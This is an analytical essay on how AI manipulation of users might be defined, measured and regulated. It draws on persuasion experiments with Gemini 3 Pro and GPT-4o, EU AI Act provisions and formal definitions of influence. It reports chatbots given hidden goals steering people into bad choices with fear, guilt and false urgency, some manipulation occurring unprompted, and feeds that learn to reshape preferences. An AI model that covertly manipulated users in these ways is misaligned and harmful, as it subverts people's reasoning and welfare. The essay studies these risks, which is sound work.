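Intent is hardest to measure for people outside the company that developed the system. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, has to judge deception from a transcript and some reference material. It rejects any definition that requires a deliberate falsehood, because "intent is not identified from the transcript", and instead counts a chatbot as deceptive if what it conveys is materially unreliable when compared with the reference material. A company could train its own system a second time in a simulation where the system's actions do not change people, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition requires, and compare the two versions. This would be expensive, and the comparison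 would be only as good as the simulation, but it would provide evidence about intent.

Leaving intent out of the definition may not help, even where intent can't be observed. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, and the words alone are not enough to tell which. An auditor who drops intent from her definition is no better at telling the two apart and only treats them alike. *ASSERT* avoids this problem for deception because it has facts to check a statement against, but there is no similar record of what the documentary viewer ought to like.

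There is good evidence that lists of known tactics miss new ones. Regulators and researchers have spent years cataloguing "dark patterns", which are visible tricks in the design of a website or app. Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that this focus misses deception built into the default settings, automatic suggestions and ordinary conversation of chatbots and similar products. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reads the European Union's AI Act as tying its ban on manipulation to intention, subliminal technique and appreciable harm, and argues that such a ban misses output that is accurate but misleading and that nobody planned.

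Attempts to stop one tactic can also encourage another. Carroll and colleagues describe how platforms became interested in optimising long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, which attracts clicks but disappoints readers. Optimising for long-term measures rewards clickbait less, but a system can also learn to change a user over many sessions, which is harder to detect.

All this counts against lists of tactics, but less against narrow definitions, most of which are not lists. A definition that requires influence to be covert and harmful already covers covert, harmful tactics that nobody has thought of. It misses new influence that is not both covert and harmful, such as the slow change in the documentary viewer. Krueger and colleagues also show that designers can guard against unforeseen tactics by removing incentives, without calling every change of mind manipulation.

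The premise about grave and lasting harm has some support. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) discusses the threat of "hypersuasion", the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for overpowering influence that is cheap to deploy on a large scale. Evidence that existing systems overpower people is weaker. Gauthier and colleagues found modest shifts in opinion among X users. However, switching the algorithm off did not produce comparable shifts back, which suggests that stopping an influence may not undo it.

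Cases that a narrow definition misses may also be hard to detect. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, observe that after people have used an adaptive system for a while, no one can tell whether it serves them very well or has changed their preferences to suit what it offers. The documentary viewer's satisfaction score would be excellent in both cases. Users complain about an ordinary faulty product, but the more effectively a product changes their tastes, the less they may complain about it. This seems to be the best reason for a definition that does not require visible harm.

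This argument still supports caution more than any particular definition. Carroll and colleagues also think precautions are warranted before anyone can measure manipulation properly. They suggest easier audits, fewer perverse incentives and better public understanding of AI systems, none of which requires classing all influence as manipulation. Forbidding useful influence can also do lasting harm. For example, a fourteen-year-old who gives up on algebra because the school switched off a good tutoring program may never return to the subject.

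### The narrow argument

Defenders of a narrow definition point out that almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them. Many such systems are valuable because of this influence, and people can agree to it. If "manipulation" covers all of it, people can no longer use the term to decide what to build, buy or forbid.

Nearly every system influences people. Even a weather app changes what its users believe about tomorrow's weather. This is a good argument against counting every significant change in people as manipulation, but a weaker argument against counting only intentional influence. The narrower definition would exclude an app scored only on the accuracy of its forecasts, because changing people's beliefs does not improve its score. It would still cover many other systems, because their reward depends on what people do.

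For example, an AI mathematics tutor has an incentive to change what a student believes. If it has learned well, it gives her fractions before percentages because that order raises her test marks, so it also intends to change her. Its influence is partly covert, since she knows that it is trying to teach her but probably not why this exercise comes next. It therefore meets, to some degree, three of the four conditions that Carroll and colleagues discuss (incentive, intent and covertness), and the only one it clearly does not meet is harm.

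This is a problem for some narrow definitions as well as for broad ones. A definition that requires incentive, intent and covertness looks strict but may still count the tutor as manipulative. Klenk's test, which is whether a system chose its method in order to reveal reasons, works better. It counts a tutor as manipulative if the tutor relies on badges and streaks because they keep children clicking, but not if it picks an exercise because the exercise makes the idea clear.

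A therapy chatbot that treats a man's fear of lifts is a harder case. It gets him to describe what he thinks will happen in a lift, then to stand in an open one, and eventually to ride up one floor. If the treatment works, his beliefs, mood and preferences all change, and he is delighted. A rule against changing any of them would forbid the treatment.

A blanket exemption for therapy from the definition of manipulation would be a mistake. Suppose a chatbot is treating a man for a fear of lifts, and its developers reward it when he reports less fear on a weekly questionnaire. It could earn the reward by treating his fear, which is what he came for. It could also earn it by being so warm and encouraging that he reports less fear than he feels to avoid disappointing it, or by persuading him to avoid lifts and think about them less.

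The man agreed to an aim and to only some ways of reaching it, so his agreement does not settle the matter either. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation, and argue that people have preferences about how they change as well as about what they become. The man might well object to losing his fear by becoming dependent on the chatbot. Consent can excuse much influence, but whether it excuses a particular method depends on what he consented to.

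The complaint that a very broad definition guides nobody also has some merit. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." It could instead have told her how much salt the meal contained. Both messages aim to change what she eats. If every such attempt counts as manipulation, the definition doesn't help a designer who wants to avoid manipulating people decide which message to remove. Klenk warns that designs meant to avoid manipulation in so broad a sense may be "overburdened with requirements".

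He also objects to definitions that are broad because they join several kinds of manipulation with "or". Different kinds need different remedies, so an engineer told to prevent "manipulation" under such a definition still has to ask which kind.

A defender of a broad definition can reply that influence comes in degrees and that measuring the degree gives guidance. The manipulation score used by Zhu and colleagues runs from 1 to about 7.4. In a test using a model of real search users, three ordinary ranking systems scored between 1.12 and 1.15, and a ranker built to maximize clicks scored 1.38. A company choosing between them would learn which one pulls users furthest from their original choices, but not whether the pull is bad for them, which is what the student and the man in the lift would want to know.

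Recent work includes both broad concerns about manipulation and narrow definitions of it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* ties it to exploiting weaknesses in how people judge. Neither definition would count the tutor as manipulative.

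### Alarms and verdicts

A definition of manipulation can be used to decide which cases deserve a closer look, or which deserve a penalty such as a fine, a ban or a blocked conversation. A broad definition suits the first use, because a false positive leads only to a review. A narrow one is better for penalties, where a false positive would punish harmless behavior. Much of the disagreement seems easier to resolve once each side says which use it has in mind. People who worry about missed cases mostly want someone to review them, while people who worry about legitimate systems such as AI tutors mostly want to keep them from being shut down.

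Kasirzadeh and Evans's two definitions could work together in this way, although they did not propose them for this purpose. Checking whether user tampering is learnable takes little more than the kind of diagram that reveals incentives, so it could serve as a first check. Checking whether a system actually exploits user tampering requires comparing it with a second, hypothetical system, so it makes sense only if the first check is positive. Even a positive result on the second check would not justify a penalty, since the tutor would fail the same test. Someone would still have to show that the influence was harmful, unwelcome, or wrong in some other way.

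The case for requiring proof of intent gets stronger as the penalty gets heavier. Carroll and colleagues mention that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom, and that removing intent from criminal law in particular is not straightforward.

Separating flags for review from findings of manipulation has two problems. First, a company that hears its tutoring program described as manipulative will take this as an accusation, even if the flag only starts a review. A neutral label, such as "influence", would reduce this problem. Second, flags cost companies money even when no penalty follows. If every flag means a month of paperwork, a cautious company may remove the feature instead, which results in over-restriction even though no one has forbidden the feature.

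If an alarm detects the documentary viewer's change of taste, but reviewers apply a definition that requires intent and harm, they will probably close the case. For slow and unintended influence, the alarm is useful only if reviewers can do something short of punishment, such as asking the company to change what it rewards.

### An invented example of the trade-off

Suppose a chatbot company has a million conversations to check, of which 1,000 are manipulative (all numbers here are invented). It can use a broad rule or a narrow one.

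| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative conversations caught | 950 | 400 |
| Manipulative conversations missed | 50 | 600 |
| Innocent conversations flagged | 199,800 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 1 in 211 | about 2 in 7 |

The broad rule catches 550 more manipulative conversations, at the price of 198,801 more false alarms. Let *M* be the cost of missing a manipulative conversation and *F* the cost of a false alarm. The broad rule is the better choice if

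550 × *M* > 198,801 × *F*

which means that a miss has to cost more than about 361 false alarms.

The broad rule wrongly flags one innocent conversation in five, which adds up to many false flags because innocent conversations are so common. If 10,000 of the million conversations were manipulative, and both rules were as accurate as before, the threshold would fall from about 361 to about 36. The case for a broad rule therefore depends heavily on how common manipulation is, which nobody knows for real systems.

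Whether a rule for flagging manipulation is defensible also depends on what happens after a flag. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flagged conversation, 361 false alarms take about twelve hours to read. A company might gladly accept that to find one chatbot persuading someone to stop taking her medicine. If a flag ends the conversation, the same rule wrongly interrupts 361 conversations, possibly including the one with the man in the lift, and may be indefensible.

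It is unclear whether such harms can be compared at all. Missed cases of manipulation vary in severity, and an average hides the difference between talking someone into buying an unnecessary phone case and talking her out of taking her medicine. The harms also fall on different people. A student who loses her tutor, for example, gains nothing from the protection of a stranger. Some people also hold that manipulating a person wrongs her in a way that other people's convenience cannot make up for.

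A company has to pick some rule, and picking the narrow one means accepting 550 more missed cases to avoid 198,801 false alarms, whether or not the company explicitly weighs one against the other. Someone may still choose the narrow rule for a different reason, because she thinks it unfair to penalise anybody on such weak evidence, whatever the totals. Those who do want to compare the harms seldom need an exact ratio. They only need to judge whether a miss is worse than about 361 false alarms, which is not hard when a false alarm leads to a two-minute review and a miss to a medical emergency.

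If the narrow rule is just the broad rule with extra conditions, running the broad rule first and penalising only what also meets the narrow one gives the same 1,399 penalties as the narrow rule alone. Any benefit from adding the broad rule has to come from the other 199,351 conversations it flags, 550 of which are manipulative. Reading them all would take more than 6,600 hours at two minutes each, and a single transcript may not show what is wrong. Looking for patterns would be more practical. If the broad rule flags a new version of the chatbot twice as often as the old one, engineers can investigate the new version and what its training rewarded.

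Counting manipulation by conversation also misses the kind of influence that most worries defenders of a broad definition, which builds up over many sessions. If the video site manipulated the documentary viewer, it did so over two years and not in any single evening, so a table with one entry per evening would show no manipulation.

The example also assumes that 1,000 conversations are manipulative, but that number depends on the definition used. If all intentional influence is manipulation, most of the 199,800 false alarms may not be false. People can use the arithmetic to help choose a rule once they roughly agree on which conversations are manipulative, but they can't use it to decide whether to include the tutor's.

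## Definitions used in experiments, laws and company rules

Anyone who wants to measure or ban manipulation needs a definition that other people can apply. This is easier for experimenters, because they can set up conditions that are otherwise hard to verify. If a researcher tells a chatbot to steer people towards a bad purchase and hide that aim, nobody has to infer intent from the chatbot's behaviour. Lawmakers also have to deal with systems whose makers gave no such instruction. The European Union has one narrow ban on manipulative AI, and in autumn 2026 the European Commission proposed two laws with much broader rules.

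### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a March 2026 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. It defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason", for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

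The title refers to harmful manipulation, but the researchers count all manipulation as harmful because they consider subverting someone's reasoning a harm in itself, which they call process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the change is bad for the person. By this definition, a chatbot that invents statistics to frighten a man into seeing a dentist has manipulated him harmfully, even if the dentist saves his tooth. Under the harm condition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, which depends on whether he is worse off on balance, the chatbot probably has not harmed him.

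The researchers tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on three subjects. Some participants considered a public policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a safe fund and a risky one. A third group chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one gentler. All participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about their subject.

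About a third of the participants used no AI and instead read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

The table gives the share of people who started on the opposite side and ended on the side that the cards or the model favoured.

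| Subject | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model with a hidden goal and manipulative techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The study reports these results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of changing sides in two groups. In finance, 327 people changed sides and 175 did not after talking to the model that had instructions to manipulate. After reading the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not. The odds ratio is therefore

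(327 ÷ 175) ÷ (153 ÷ 282) ≈ 3.44

The corresponding figure is 2.10 for public policy and 1.42 for health. Among people who already leaned the model's way, the researchers counted those who moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement. In finance, 49% did so with the manipulative model, 42% with the other model and 17% with the cards.

The researchers also offered people a chance to act on their views. On public policy, about 40% of those who had talked to either version of the model agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read the cards. In finance, 62% and 60% of those who had talked to the two versions staked a real bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. Participants learned afterwards that the investment was fictitious. Differences in donations to a political cause were not statistically significant.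 In health, the model made no detectable difference to whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

These results measure influence in general, although the definition covers only manipulation. Someone who switches to the safe fund because the chatbot clearly explained risk counts the same as someone who switches because it frightened them. The researchers therefore call the measure "persuasive efficacy". They also suggest that conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investments better than cards could. If so, good teaching may account for part of the study's largest effect.

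The results in health may have been weak partly because participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. Its safety training may have made it cautious about medical topics. The cards were also unusually convincing in health, where the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Among people who already leaned the right way, 50% moved closer to full agreement after talking to the model with only a hidden goal, compared with 58% after reading the cards.

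### Frequency and success

To measure process harm, the researchers had a second language model check each reply in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. These included appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, social pressure and maligning a group of people. The second model found at least one technique in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a hidden goal.

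About one reply in eleven contained a manipulative technique even though nobody had asked for one. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which another language model played the participant. The rates in these were higher, at 64.5% and 22.3%, but fell to 1.9% when the researchers told Gemini only to help the participant decide. Giving the model a side to argue for seems to have caused much of the manipulation.

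The manipulative version of the model used these techniques more than three times as often in the real conversations about public policy, but was not significantly better at changing beliefs or actions. Some techniques may have backfired. People changed their views less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more in those where the model maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the person. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already refusing to change their mind.

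The researchers conclude that how often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds need separate tests. One version of the model would count as far more manipulative than the other if manipulation were defined by the techniques used, but the two would count as about equal if it were defined by whether minds changed.

But the evidence that frequency does not predict success comes mainly from public policy, the only subject in which the researchers counted techniques. In health, the model told to manipulate was significantly better than the other version at changing people's minds and at strengthening their existing preferences. In finance, it was better at strengthening them. The techniques may therefore matter more in some subjects than in others.

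Counting manipulative replies is also difficult, even with a narrow definition and a list of eight techniques. The language model that acted as judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set made up largely of borderline replies. The researchers then asked experts to label a small sample from that set. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with ordinary raters, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

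Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to commit money in the health and policy studies, although their beliefs strengthened less often. These comparisons combined the different versions of the experiment, so they show how readily people in each country changed, not how much of that change AI caused.

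### An experiment with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller randomised experiment in which 233 people considered imaginary problems, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three bad ones, which made harm easier to measure. Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

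All the chatbots used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One had instructions to help the user. Another's instructions offered it 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the good one. A third had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the emotional problems, people switched to a bad option in 42% of cases with each of the manipulative chatbots and in 13% with the helpful one. In the financial problems, they switched in about 60% of cases with each manipulative chatbot. For the helpful one, the paper gives 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, which is consistent with Google DeepMind's results on public policy.

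Sabour and colleagues describe manipulation as covert influence that serves hidden objectives. Most participants in their experiment did not seem to notice the manipulation, and more than three-quarters of those who talked to a manipulative chatbot found the chatbot helpful. In the financial problems, however, 13% of people with the first manipulative chatbot and 29% of those with the one that had tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. On Susser and colleagues' view, if a person recognizes a chatbot's ulterior motive, the chatbot has only attempted to manipulate her, even if she then follows its advice.

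A definition that requires a hidden objective also excludes the helpful chatbot, although some of its users switched to bad options too. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model may have contributed. If training made a chatbot so agreeable that it endorsed whatever users were inclined to do, it could lead them to bad choices without a hidden objective, and this definition would not count that as manipulation.

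The harm condition was easy to apply because the researchers had decided in advance which options were bad. For example, they counted venting without reflecting on the problem as a bad way to handle a quarrel. Outside a laboratory, somebody would have to defend that judgement for the particular person and quarrel.

Both experiments show that language models can steer people when instructed to, but not how often ordinary products do so. The points in the GPT-4o experiment were part of the chatbot's instructions rather than a reward in training, so the experiment does not test whether a system would learn to manipulate from its incentives, as the documentary viewer's feed might have done.

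### Company tests and rules

Google had already used some results from its studies in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model and its tests, and in a report under the Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. The definition based on reasoning is therefore part of how Google assesses its products.

A company testing a model before release has a practical reason to prefer such a definition, because it can examine what the model writes but cannot yet see how it will affect the people who use it. The researchers point out that if manipulative techniques reliably predicted success, counting them would also be a useful way to estimate a model's effect on people. Their own results on public policy give little support to the idea that the techniques predict success.

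Other companies may not measure the same thing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports that several developers refer to harmful manipulation or related concepts in their public documents, and gives as examples a model card from Meta, OpenAI's Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave) and a 2024 Anthropic study of how persuasive language models are. Persuasiveness is a much broader measure than manipulation, because a model can become more persuasive by offering better evidence. A company could therefore report a rise in persuasiveness when manipulation had not risen.

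### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems outright. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* discusses the wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which the final law follows closely. In that wording, the ban applies if:

1. the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
2. its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group;
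3. it does this by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision;
4. the person therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken; and
5. this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to her or to others.

The ban is narrow because all five conditions must hold. In the first two, "purposefully" suggests that someone must have meant to manipulate, but "objective or effect" suggests that an unplanned result can be enough. *Beyond Accuracy* interprets the ban as requiring intent, while the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says it applies even without intent.

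The second reading makes the law easier to enforce against systems that learn from people. Under the first, a video company could argue that it chose a target for watch time, not a manipulative technique. That argument would not be enough under the second reading, though a regulator would still have to prove the other conditions.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), approved in draft that February, are meant to help with such questions. According to a summary in Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines distinguish the banned practices from "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. They also treat some dark patterns as manipulative or deceptive techniques. The mathematics tutor should be safe under this approach if it is open about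 what it is trying to teach, even if it does not explain every choice of exercise.

The second condition refers to behaviour, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* argues that this is a mistake. A system that learns what people like also changes what they like, and their behaviour may not change until much later. The paper proposes also banning the purposeful distortion of preferences. This would make one part of the documentary viewer's case easier. A lawyer could already point out that her behaviour has changed, since she now watches clips, but would struggle to identify a single decision that the site distorted. It would be easier to describe how her preferences changed over two years.

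It is also unclear when someone has made an "informed decision". The same paper suggests four requirements: she understands the decision, has accurate information, has not been manipulated, and understands how AI influenced her. Requiring the absence of manipulation is awkward in a law against manipulation, because if every successful manipulation makes a decision uninformed, the third condition adds nothing to the first. The requirement to understand the AI's influence is very demanding. Few people could explain why a feed showed them one video and not another, so most choices about what to watch would count as uninformed.

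The fourth condition requires comparing what the person did with what they would have done otherwise. Courts are used to making this comparison for a single purchase, but it is harder to make for a habit that formed over hundreds of evenings.

The fifth condition excludes the most. Nobody in Google DeepMind's American finance study could lose more than 50 cents of a bonus, so even the most manipulative conversation would be very unlikely to meet it. The researchers set a lower standard for harm in their experiments partly because it would be wrong to harm participants significantly. They also note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. The documentary viewer has lost an interest she once valued, but she enjoys her evenings, and a court may well decide that her loss is not significant harm.

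### Cases the ban may miss

The Commission's first proposal for the ban, from 2021, covered subliminal techniques but did not yet mention manipulative or deceptive ones. In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the lawyer Tegan Cohen argues that the proposal targeted hidden content when the real problem is hidden intent. A film that flashes pictures of diseased lungs too briefly for anyone to see hides its content. When a tobacco company pays popular people to include cigarettes in their social media posts, viewers see the content but not the purpose. This second kind of case seems more typical of online manipulation.

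Subliminal techniques are also hard to prove. Once a viewer notices a hidden image, it is arguably no longer subliminal. Some images are visible but easy to miss, such as a dollar bill that appeared in the lettuce of a chicken burger in a KFC advertisement. Websites can achieve a similar effect by drawing attention elsewhere. For example, a budget airline may preselect a seat that costs extra and mention the free alternative in small print. The small print is visible, so it is doubtful that the technique is subliminal, but the airline is counting on customers to miss it.

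The later wording covers some of these cases by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques. It also replaces the 2021 requirement of physical or psychological harm with one of significant harm, which can include financial loss. But Cohen's broader criticism of the harm condition still applies. A campaign that manipulated a million voters might do no measurable harm to any one of them and still damage an election. It can also be very hard to show that a complicated system caused a particular harm.

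Cohen also objects that a separate ban in the proposal, Article 5(1)(b), protected only groups that were vulnerable because of age or disability. Machine learning can find weaknesses in individuals outside these groups, such as a tendency to spend more late at night, and can adjust its approach each time they respond. The Parliament's wording added people's known or predicted personality traits. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* would extend this to other psychological traits, such as suggestibility.

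That paper also proposes definitions for the techniques in Article 5(1)(a). It defines subliminal influence broadly, to include cases where a person sees the message but is likely to be unaware of the attempt to influence her, of how the influence works, or of its effects on her decisions, values or beliefs. For manipulative techniques, it uses the draft definition that Carroll and colleagues later dropped.

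That definition might cover the mathematics tutor on its own. It is less risky within Article 5, which also has a harm condition, because teaching someone percentages does them no significant harm. A law can use a broad definition of a manipulative technique if another condition excludes most harmless cases. If the harm condition were weakened, as critics of the ban might like, the definition of a technique would matter much more.

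The Parliament's text also exempted subliminal techniques used for approved therapeutic purposes, if the patient had given specific informed consent. This would help protect treatments like the chatbot for a fear of lifts. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* is cautious about the exemption because the European Medicines Agency does not regulate digital therapies. A developer could call a chatbot therapeutic without anyone having checked whether it works.

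### Emotional dependency and the KIDS Act

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends* that Article 14 would apply to AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

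The rule doesn't require proof that anyone meant to create dependency or concealed anything. It also covers harm that builds up slowly. Roeingh describes a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, and promises always to be there. No single message is obviously harmful, but over several months the child may come to rely on the chatbot and spend less time with other people. A ban that applies only when a specific decision was distorted might not cover this.

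A rule with so few conditions risks restricting too much. A chatbot's warmth may comfort a lonely teenager but also encourage dependency. Roeingh points out that the proposal does not ban emotional engagement, so providers would have to judge when attachment becomes dependency. That point may differ between a ten-year-old and a seventeen-year-old. Providers would have to assess the risk before releasing a product, although the harm may appear only after months of use. All except the smallest companies would also have to keep monitoring after release.

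The proposal's limits on memory show how a safeguard can remove a benefit. By default, a chatbot could not use information from a minor's earlier conversations, because remembering makes it feel more like a friend. The proposal makes an exception where memory is necessary for safety. For example, if a child has mentioned suicidal thoughts, a chatbot with no record of them may miss a serious warning in a later conversation. The exception would not cover a shy student who wants the chatbot to remember what she finds difficult.

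Chatbots can also become consistently agreeable and affectionate through training, but Roeingh notes that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train them. A provider could remove a feature that says "I missed you" and keep rewarding the chatbot in training for whatever brings the child back. If the resulting behaviour were likely to create dependency, it would still break the rule, but regulators would be dealing with the effects of training one by one.

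### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices and apply to adults as well as children. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10(1) would forbid businesses to design or run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or likely to materially distort their economic behaviour in other ways.

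The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already contains similar wording, but that wording applies only to those platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law cover. The new rule would apply to every business with an online interface. The clause does not require intent, secrecy or significant harm, and the word "likely" means that a regulator could act before anyone is harmed.

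The proposal combines this general rule with a list of designs that would always be unfair. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of false claims that a product has almost sold out. The Commission could add to the list without a new law.

The proposal would let the Commission fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain infringements that affect much of the Union, which adds to the risk of over-restriction. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but think parts of the text still need to be clarified or improved.

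The proposal would also let people turn off addictive features, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Digital Fairness Act*. This protects the choice of people who like such features, but it helps only those who want to turn them off. The documentary viewer now likes the clips and would probably leave them on. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) similarly complains that the proposal leaves too much of the work of avoiding manipulation to users.

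The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. Engagement-driven feeds come closer to meeting a legal definition of harm that counts lost time than one that requires physical injury. Someone must still decide which hours a person has lost, and the documentary viewer's own answer would have changed as her tastes did.

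Neither proposal is law yet. As of mid-November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not taken positions on the Digital Fairness Act.

The table compares these definitions and rules using Carroll and colleagues' four conditions. "No" means that the definition or rule does not require the condition, although it may still cover a case that meets it. The entry for Article 5 uses the Parliament's 2023 wording.

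| Definition or rule | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's definition of manipulation | No | Yes, "deliberately" | Not always, though it refers to subverting transparency | Always present, because subverting reason counts as harm |
| Google DeepMind's count of eight techniques | No | No | No | No separate test |
| Definition in the experiment with 233 people | No, the points were only in the instructions | Yes, a hidden objective | Yes | Built into the bad options |
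| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Disputed | Only for subliminal techniques | Yes, significant harm, actual or likely |
| Proposed definition of "purposefully manipulative" techniques in Article 5(1)(a) | Yes | Yes | Yes, to a high degree | No, but Article 5 requires it separately |
| KIDS Act proposal, Article 14(1)(a) | No | No | No | Likely emotional dependency |
| Digital Fairness Act proposal, Article 10(1) | No | No | No | No, likely deception, manipulation or distortion is enough |

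## Baselines: how people would have changed without the system

Suppose the documentary viewer had a baby during her two years on the video site. She now has only twenty free minutes in the evening, and she might have come to prefer clips whatever site she used. Measuring how much the site changed her means comparing her with the person she would have become without it, and nobody can observe that person. A baseline is the course of events used in the comparison instead. Several baselines are possible, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

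### A formal definition of influence

The most exact definition of influence comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write θ for a person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she judges what the system does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Over *H* steps she passes through the states θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1}, which make up her path. Nobody can predict her path exactly, so each policy π gives a probability distribution over possible paths. The inaction policy, π_noop, always does nothing, and the distribution under it is her natural evolution. A policy π influences her if

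P(path | π) ≠ P(path | π_noop)

Suppose that without the site, 30% of a group of similar viewers would come to prefer clips, and that with it, 80% do (these numbers are invented). The site influences the group's preferences, but nobody can tell whether any particular viewer who changed would have changed anyway.

The definition also covers systems that keep people from changing. If most fans of true-crime videos would otherwise lose interest by thirty, but a site's steady supply keeps them watching until fifty, the site has influenced them even though their tastes never changed.

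This notion of influence is very broad because any difference counts, however small. Under the same paper's definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that objective changes the distribution of paths. This includes changes that are only side effects, so the definition covers more than the test for a route to reward through the person's tastes.

To apply the definition, researchers need something that stands in for the system's absence, and a way to measure how large the difference is.

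### The person's starting point

The simplest baseline is a person's tastes on the day she joined a site, which the site only has to record. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) suggest this baseline as a rough method for cases where little change is likely.

But *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a paper on the side effects of AI systems, points out that this baseline counts all natural change as a side effect. A system penalized for every departure from the starting point can gain by reversing changes it did not cause, which *Low impact agency* (2023) calls the interference problem. If a boy who used to like cartoons becomes interested in chemistry, a feed with this penalty has an incentive to show him more cartoons.

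### Doing nothing

The inaction policy avoids that problem, because the boy would become interested in chemistry with or without the feed. But doing nothing is harder to define for a feed than for a robot, which can stand still. A feed could show a blank page, leave yesterday's page up, or not exist at all. Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, and advise extra caution about influence where the policy is especially hard to define.

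*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) warns that inaction is not always a safe policy. A chatbot treating a man's fear of lifts, for example, could frighten him if it stopped replying while he was in one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that a system is not penalized for side effects that inaction would also have caused. The chatbot could therefore frighten the man as much as silence would have, and a comparison with inaction would show no influence.

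If the comparison runs from the first day, a system can also reduce its measured influence by undoing its own work, which researchers call offsetting. For example, a mathematics tutor that has already been rewarded for a student's test marks would score better if the student then forgot percentages. One remedy is to restart the comparison at every step and ask what would happen if the system did nothing from then on. The student would still know percentages if the tutor did nothing, so the tutor gains nothing by making her forget them.

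Restarting the comparison can miss slow changes. If it starts each evening from the documentary viewer's current tastes, it never compares her with the person she would have been had she not joined the site. Offsetting an earlier effect is also sometimes good. A news feed that has spread a false story, for example, ought to correct it.

Even when inaction is clearly defined, it may not lead to a single natural outcome. *SafeLife 1.0* handles this by simulating many copies of a world without the agent's actions and comparing the distribution of outcomes with the distribution when the agent acts. This is close to the formal definition, which also compares distributions. The method takes a lot of computation even in a simulation, and it can't be used on real people because they can't be copied.

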